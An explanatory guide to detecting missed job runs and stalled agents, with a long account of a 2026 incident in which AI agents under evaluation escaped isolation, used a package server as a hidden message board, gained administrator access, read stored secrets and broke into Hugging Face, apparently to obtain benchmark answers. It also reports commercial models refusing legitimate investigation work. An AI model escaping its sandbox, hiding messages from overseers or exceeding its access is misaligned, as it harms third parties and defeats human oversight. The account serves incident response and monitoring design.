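If the system were high-risk, the records in its required logs would have to be kept for at least six months despite the shorter periods, unless data protection or other law provided otherwise.

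## Noticing missing runs and acting on alerts

Every record described so far begins when a program does something. If cron fails to start the nightly email script, the script makes no system calls and sends no requests to the gateway, so there is nothing to log. The logs can be complete and unaltered even if no customer got a reminder.

### Why a job that never starts produces no error

A program has to be running to report an error. When the email script crashes, it can print a message, and it ends with an exit code other than 0. But if the server was off at 2 a.m., or an administrator accidentally deleted the script's line from the cron table, the script never started, so there is no message or exit code.

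Most alerts don't catch missing runs, because they are triggered by something in a log, such as the word "error". Suppose a nightly script fails about one night in ten, so the operator gets around three alerts a month. If someone then deletes the cron line that starts it, the alerts stop, and the job appears to have become more reliable.

The operator could check the system log each morning for the line that cron normally writes when it starts a job, but few people will keep doing that for long. Customers are also unlikely to report missing payment reminders.

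### A deadline for each run

A monitor on another machine can do this check automatically. The job sends the monitor a check-in, and the monitor raises an alert if the check-in doesn't arrive by a deadline. The deadline is the scheduled time plus a grace period for late runs. The operator can take the scheduled time from the inventory.

The email script's cron line could look like this:

`0 2 * * * checkin late-reminders start; python3 /opt/jobs/send_mail.py && checkin late-reminders done`

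Here `checkin` stands for a short script that sends the job's name and status to the monitor. The `&&` ensures that the second check-in goes out only if the email script exits with code 0. The semicolon after the first check-in lets the emails go out even when the monitor is unreachable. `checkin` also needs a time limit of a few seconds, or an unresponsive monitor could hold up the job.

The script normally takes three seconds. With a grace period of ten minutes, one week might go like this:

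| Night | What happens | "start" arrives | "done" arrives | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The script sends 30 emails | 02:00:00 | 02:00:03 | None |
| Tuesday | The server is off | Never | Never | 02:10, job did not start |
| Wednesday | The script hangs while waiting for the mail provider | 02:00:00 | Never | 02:10, job started but did not finish |
| Thursday | The provider is slow | 02:00:00 | 02:12:00 | 02:10, cleared at 02:12 |
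| Friday | A fault leaves the script's customer list empty | 02:00:00 | 02:00:01 | None |

Thursday's alert is a false alarm. A 30-minute grace period would have prevented it but delayed Tuesday's alert until 02:30. That delay doesn't matter if nobody will deal with a missing reminder before 8 a.m., and in that case the operator may as well set the deadline at 7 a.m. A job that other jobs depend on needs a shorter grace period.

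Changes to the schedule can cause false alarms too. When British clocks went back on 25 October 2026, a 2 a.m. job on a server using British time moved from 01:00 to 02:00 UTC. A monitor still set to 01:00 UTC would raise an alert every night until someone corrected the time. If a job has an end date of 31 December, the monitor will also raise an alert on 1 January, which may be useful as a last reminder to the owner to renew the job or remove it from the monitor's list.

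The monitor can also stop without anyone noticing. A simple safeguard is to have it send a message every morning with the number of jobs that checked in, to someone who will notice if the message doesn't arrive.

### Check-ins from programs without a schedule

The file watcher runs continuously, so it has no scheduled start to miss, but it can check in at regular intervals instead. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for these check-ins, so that one dashboard can follow agents built with different software. They describe the October draft, version 0.1, as a proposal rather than an approved standard, and they report no trials of it. ASP's check-ins, called "heartbeats", are unrelated to OpenClaw's heartbeat turns.

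Under ASP, each agent registers with a status server and declares a check-in interval of 1 to 300 seconds. If the server receives no check-in for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies the dashboards. With one check-in a minute, the operator would learn of a dead file watcher within two and a half minutes. Waiting longer than one interval allows for one lost check-in and some network delay.

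ASP alone would not detect Tuesday's missing run. The server monitors check-ins only from registered agents, and a script can't register if it doesn't start. If the script registered on Monday and signed off properly when it finished, the server stopped monitoring it then. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that something longer-lived, such as the hosting platform, report on behalf of short-lived agents. But ASP has no standard field for an expected start time, so nightly jobs still need a monitor configured with their schedule.

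### Progress, completion and the intended effect

An agent can also keep checking in on time after its work has stopped. This can happen if the check-ins come from a separate thread, which keeps running when the program's main loop is stuck. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending check-ins from the main loop and including a progress counter, `progressSeq`. The agent increases the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call or a tool call, and declares the maximum time allowed between increases.

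Suppose an agent checks in every ten seconds and declares a two-minute limit on how long its counter can stay unchanged. The counter rises to 42 at 09:00:10 and is still 42 at 09:02:10, so the server marks the agent "stalled". The first check-in with a higher count clears the mark. The rule applies only while the agent reports a task as working or retrying, so an agent waiting for a person's approval doesn't count as stalled. The limit should depend on the work, because generating images can take much longer than generating text.

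ASP's counter cannot distinguish useful steps from useless ones. The agent that AgentSight detected repeating the same faulty web search would appear to make steady progress under ASP, because each search counts as a completed tool call. ASP also lets an agent declare a maximum duration for a task, which would eventually expose the loop.

A completion report has a similar weakness because it comes from the job itself. On Friday, the email script sent "done" after emailing nobody, the same signal it would have sent after emailing all 3,000 customers.

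To find out whether the job had its intended effect, the operator needs to check other records. For example, a second job at 2:30 a.m. could count the customers with overdue payments in the accounting system and compare that number with the number of emails the provider accepted after 2 a.m. A fixed rule such as "at least one email" would raise a false alert on a day when everyone had paid. The second job shouldn't use the script's customer list, because both counts would then have been zero on Friday.

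| Signal | What the operator learns | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "start" | The scheduler launched the job | The script hangs |
| Progress counter | The agent is completing steps | It keeps repeating a useless step |
| "done" | The script exited without an error | It emailed nobody, or everybody |
| Comparison with the provider | The expected number of emails went out | The emails had the wrong text |

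### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the benchmark's solutions.

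In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several signals that its staff received in the preceding weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions none |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections | Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
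| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a server that stored software packages | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and revoked their credentials |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
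| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |

The tool worked on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The report doesn't explain why on-call staff let the run continue. A port sweep may have seemed normal for agents assigned to attack software.

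What the responders learned doesn't seem to have reached many people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board when staff repaired the package server on 5 and 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

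Neither company could identify the cause from its own records alone. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) still described the model behind the attack as unknown. Four days later, OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

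The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI keeps them. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come at a weekend. OpenAI doesn't say whether the weekend timing affected its response. The intruders at Hugging Face also moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

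Most of what is known about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned changes.

### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, for signs of misbehaviour. This might have helped, but before the incident OpenAI had focused the monitoring mostly on its employees' coding agents rather than on research work such as the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

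That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident and improving its methods with hindsight. The report also gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary runs. The alert on 27 June had already given responders far more than a day's warning, so another alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

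The second rule would require responders to have evidence that a run is safe before letting it continue, so they would stop it if they were unsure. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agents could still run for an hour after the monitor flagged them, in addition to the time the monitor took to flag them.

### What Hugging Face could recover

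An agent can take many actions in an hour. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the incident from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from that period, an average of about 160 an hour. The last action came after Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

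Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over a machine hosted by another company and used it as a base. Their logs on that machine are the main source for the reconstruction. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion and then compared them with records from its own platform, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The comparison matters because an agent's own log can be incomplete or false.

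Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs and could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted material in them. Its interactive replay gives a total of 17,613 recovered actions. Nobody has published how many actions the agents took, so what share of them this record covers is unknown.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial language models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. It advises others to have a self-hosted model ready before an incident. Any operator who plans to use a model to analyze logs should test it in advance on logs that contain real attack commands.

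### Who receives an alert and who may stop a job

The customer service employee who owns the email script can decide whether the reminders should go out, but may be asleep at 2 a.m. and probably can't log in to the server. An on-call engineer can stop the script but may not know whether the 3,000 emails are a mistake or a planned announcement.

It makes sense to let the engineer pause the job without asking anyone and have the owner decide whether it resumes. The inventory entry should name both people and a substitute for each. OpenAI is making a similar change by specifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service.

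A missing run needs a different response, because the engineer may have to start the job rather than stop it. Starting it is simple after Tuesday's failure, when the script sent nothing. On Wednesday, the script may have sent 17 of the 30 emails before it hung, so the alert should show where to find the intent and result records and whether the job is safe to repeat.

Ending the chat session may not stop an agent, because its background jobs can keep running. ASP lets an operator mark an agent "quarantined", and the agent can't remove the mark. But ASP only reports the agent's status, so another program has to end the process or refuse its requests. To stop the email script, the operator can disable its cron line, end any run in progress and revoke its credential at the gateway.

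The operator should then repeat the inventory search to check that everything has stopped. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the affected model family had been shut down. They later found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Stopping a job doesn't remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate run regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server using material that earlier agents had left there. An operator who stops a compromised job therefore also needs to replace every key the job could have read and look for accounts or schedules it created.

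### How false alarms affect both decisions

Suppose an operator monitors 40 nightly jobs. Each has a 1% chance of finishing late on any night for a harmless reason, and each fails to run about once a year. Over 30 nights, the operator can expect 12 false alarms and about three real ones. Nearly four in five alerts are therefore false, and the engineer on call will soon learn to ignore them.

If longer grace periods reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, the operator gets about one false alarm a month and still gets the three real alerts. Each real alert arrives later, but somebody is more likely to read it.

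Some false alarms come from a fault in the reporting rather than in the job. ASP has an optional check for this. When an agent stops checking in, the server can send one request to a web address the agent provided. If the agent answers, the server can note in the alert that the process is running but its reports are not arriving. Combining several weak signals can also help. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals from everyday noise, and says that a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion.

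False alarms do more harm when an alert can stop work. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in a thousand and a company has 5,000 runs a day, responders will investigate five harmless runs a day and pause any they can't clear in time. Researchers who keep losing work this way will press for a weaker rule. OpenAI hasn't published how often its monitors raise an alert or how many alerts end in a pause, so it is too early to say whether its 30-minute rule will last.

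An operator can limit the disruption from automatic pauses by using them only where a delay does little harm. Customer reminders can wait an hour, so an unexplained jump from 30 emails to 300 is a good reason to hold them at the gateway. A nightly backup should normally continue while someone investigates, because a missed backup may do more damage than an unusual one.

Anyone who dismisses an alert should record the reason and what they found where the next responder will look. If the same system raises another alert within a few weeks, the new alert and that note should go to a second person. On 5 July, OpenAI's incident leaders could have learned from such a note about the message board that responders had found eight days earlier.
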